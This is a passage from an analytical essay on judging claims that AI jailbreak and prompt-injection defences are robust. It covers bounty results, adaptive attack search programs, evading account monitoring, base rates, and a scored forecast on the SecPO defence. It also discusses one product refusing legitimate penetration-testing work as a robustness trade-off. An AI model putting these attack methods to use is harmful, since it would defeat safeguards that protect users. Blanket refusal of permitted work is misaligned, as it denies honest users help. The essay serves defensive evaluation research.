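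These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. An average of 36 seconds per attempt suggests that many attempts were quick or automated. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, averaging one per 334 hours of work, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. So the bounty is fairly good evidence that finding one takes more than 300 hours of that kind of effort on average, but it can't establish much beyond that.

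Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government restricted access shortly afterwards because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The statement about the bounty was still accurate, because it described what participants had found. But a reader who took it to mean that nobody would soon find a serious weakness would have been wrong within weeks.

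The case also illustrates an advantage companies have over papers: they can repair a product and have it tested again, which seldom happens with published defenses. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known attack, not variations on it, and if 1% of attempts still got through independently, an attacker would need 69 for an even chance of success. Two weeks later, though, FAR.AI's program found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

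According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, outside testing by FAR.AI also led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. New releases don't always improve in every domain, however. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse that their expert had found in Grok 4.3, but had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

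Companies can also monitor accounts and close them, so a real attacker may get fewer attempts than the hundreds that academic tests usually allow. An attack that works on average once in 50 tries is almost certain to succeed within 800 tries, but has only a 33% chance within 20. Monitoring helps only if the company closes the account in time, and in GAO's covert test the only suspension came after the testing had ended. An attacker can also open more accounts.

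A product may resist attacks partly because it refuses legitimate work. Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to limit such help to people it can trust. Blocking a whole category is safer than trying to recognize bad intentions, and it makes a claim of robustness easier to believe. But it also denies honest users help with legitimate work, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

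Finally, companies often claim less than researchers do. A paper may report 2% attack success, which anyone can check, while a company may say only that any single safeguard can fail. That statement is nearly impossible to refute, so a low failure rate for claims like it would mean very little.

The academic base rate therefore applies best when a company reports a precise, impressive score from its own static test. It applies less well to a limited claim backed by months of paid attacks, such as a statement that finding a universal jailbreak takes hundreds of hours. A starting chance of 25% to 60% that such a claim holds up seems defensible, and the range is wide because nobody has counted how often such claims do. For a claim that nobody can jailbreak a product at all, the starting chance should be close to zero, since AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it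 tested.

### Reasons to move off the base rate

A base rate is a starting point, and details of a particular defense can justify moving a long way from it.

A report that designers tested their own defense adaptively deserves little weight by itself. Designers had run adaptive tests on ten of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, and Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. The report deserves much more weight if the designers' attack also breaks comparable defenses, because that shows the attack is strong enough to find flaws.

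*MINE* (2026) describes a defense against prompt injection that filters out passages unrelated to the user's question. Its designers tested it with one adaptive attack, which plants two on-topic passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. The designers deserve credit for reporting the higher figure, but a single hand-designed attack leaves many others untried.

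In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead used the search program that had defeated MetaSecAlign in tests by Nasr and colleagues. With up to 800 attempts per case on AgentDojo, the program succeeded 81.3% of the time against an undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against the same model trained with MetaSecAlign's method, and 8.8% against SecPO. Because the program succeeded so often against the older method, its low success rate against SecPO is meaningful evidence that SecPO works. The ordinary fixed attack had shown almost no difference between the two defenses, with success rates of 2.2% and 0%.

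**Stated attacker effort.** A success rate is hard to use without the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the query limit alone made a large difference to the most resistant model's score. Attempts also differ in quality, so a thousand random ones can be a weaker test than a few dozen by someone who knows what tends to work. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert specified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

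If a correct proof covers the whole safety claim, the rate at which other defenses have failed is almost irrelevant. The remaining doubts are whether the software matches the mathematics and whether real attackers will stay within the threat model.

**Public access for attackers.** Nasr and colleagues ask designers to release their code and give people an easy way to attack the defense. Open access provides almost no evidence without recorded attempts, and most published defenses never attract an attacker. Surviving a year of open access with prize money and a public count of attempts would be strong evidence.

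**Past claims.** A team's earlier results can update the starting estimate through the same beta-binomial model used for the base rate. A 25% starting estimate can count as one imaginary success and three imaginary failures. If the team's last three claims all held, the estimate rises to 4/7, or 57%. If its last two failed, it falls to 1/6, or 17%. Companies' records also seem to persist. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the two models that did best or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it found many in both versions of Grok.

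**Robustness with high ordinary accuracy.** High ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, was another warning sign in the CIFAR-10 results. Eight of the nine models that scored above 89% had material shortfalls, compared with one of the other 16. At the time, making a model robust lowered its ordinary accuracy, and a model that seemed to have avoided that loss usually hadn't become robust. Within this small group, low ordinary accuracy had a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favor of a claim, nearly as much as the illustrative outside test, and checking it takes no work. But the 89% threshold fits so well partly because it was chosen after seeing the results. It is also out of date, since the leading RobustBench model now combines 94% ordinary accuracy with 74% robust accuracy, after far more training. It is better to compare a model with the best ones from the same period that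 outsiders have verified.

The table gives rough likelihood ratios for these features. They are judgments, not measurements. A ratio above 1 favors the claim.

| Feature | Suggested likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Adaptive self-test, with no sign that the attack is strong | 1 to 1.3 |
| Adaptive self-test with an attack that breaks comparable defenses | 2 to 4 |
| Number and type of attempts clearly stated | 1.2 to 1.5 |
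| Checked proof that covers the whole claim | Over 100 |
| A year of public access, with prizes and many recorded attempts, and no break | 3 to 10 |
| The same team's last two claims failed | 0.6 |
| Image classifier with unusually high ordinary accuracy for its time | 0.1 to 0.5 |

A reader shouldn't multiply every ratio that applies, because careful teams tend to do several of these things together. Two or three largely unrelated features are usually enough.

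### A forecast that can be scored

SecPO is a good subject for a forecast because its designers made a precise claim in October 2026 and released their code, training data and model. It is also hard to forecast because there is strong evidence on both sides.

The defense changes how a model learns to ignore planted instructions. MetaSecAlign trained a model to prefer answers that follow the user, while keeping its behavior close to that of the undefended model reading the same poisoned text. But the undefended model often obeys such text, so this limited the defended model's improvement. SecPO instead keeps the defended model close to how the undefended model behaves when the planted text is absent. The designers also trained a small Llama model against attacks that a search program improved during training, with 240 attempts per example, and then reused those attacks to train the larger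 Qwen model.

Chen and colleagues have unusual expertise in attacks. One of them, Chawin Sitawarin, built the search program that Nasr and colleagues used, and another, David Wagner, co-wrote the image-classifier studies of 2017 and 2018. But the 8.8% is still a self-report, and members of the team also designed StruQ and MetaSecAlign, both of which failed badly on retesting.

The middle of the earlier range for language-model defenses is a 15% chance that the claim holds. The strong adaptive test might multiply the odds by 3, the stated effort by 1.5, and the failure of the team's two earlier defenses by 0.6. Training against improving attacks may add another factor of 1.5, because that approach lasted best for image classifiers. Together these factors raise the chance to 42%, leaving a 58% chance of a material shortfall. The forecast should be somewhat higher than 58%, because several teams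 may try to break the defense, only one has to succeed, and they will have better models to attack with than the designers did.

There is an estimated 60% chance that someone will publish a qualifying test of SecPO by December 31, 2027. If an outside team runs such a test by then, there is an estimated 65% chance that at least one will find a material shortfall.

The forecast needs a rule for deciding the outcome, because developers and attackers often disagree about what counts as a break. Days after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. These are the rules for SecPO:

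- The test uses the released Qwen model with the designers' settings, and the same 80 AgentDojo cases.
- The attacker makes no more than 800 attempts per case and doesn't use the defended model's weights. Practice on other cases is allowed.
- None of the testers is an author of the SecPO paper, and they publish their results by the deadline, with the successful attacks available for checking.
- A material shortfall means success on at least 16 of the 80 cases. The designers' 8.8% is seven cases, and a rise of more than 10 points requires at least 16.
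- If the designers dispute the result within 60 days, a third team replays the saved attacks, and its count decides the outcome.
- If nobody publishes a qualifying test, the 65% forecast is void. It does not count as a success for the defense.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 65% forecast would score 0.12 if a qualifying test finds a material shortfall and 0.42 if every such test finds none. The 60% forecast would score 0.16 if a qualifying test appears and 0.36 if none does. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.
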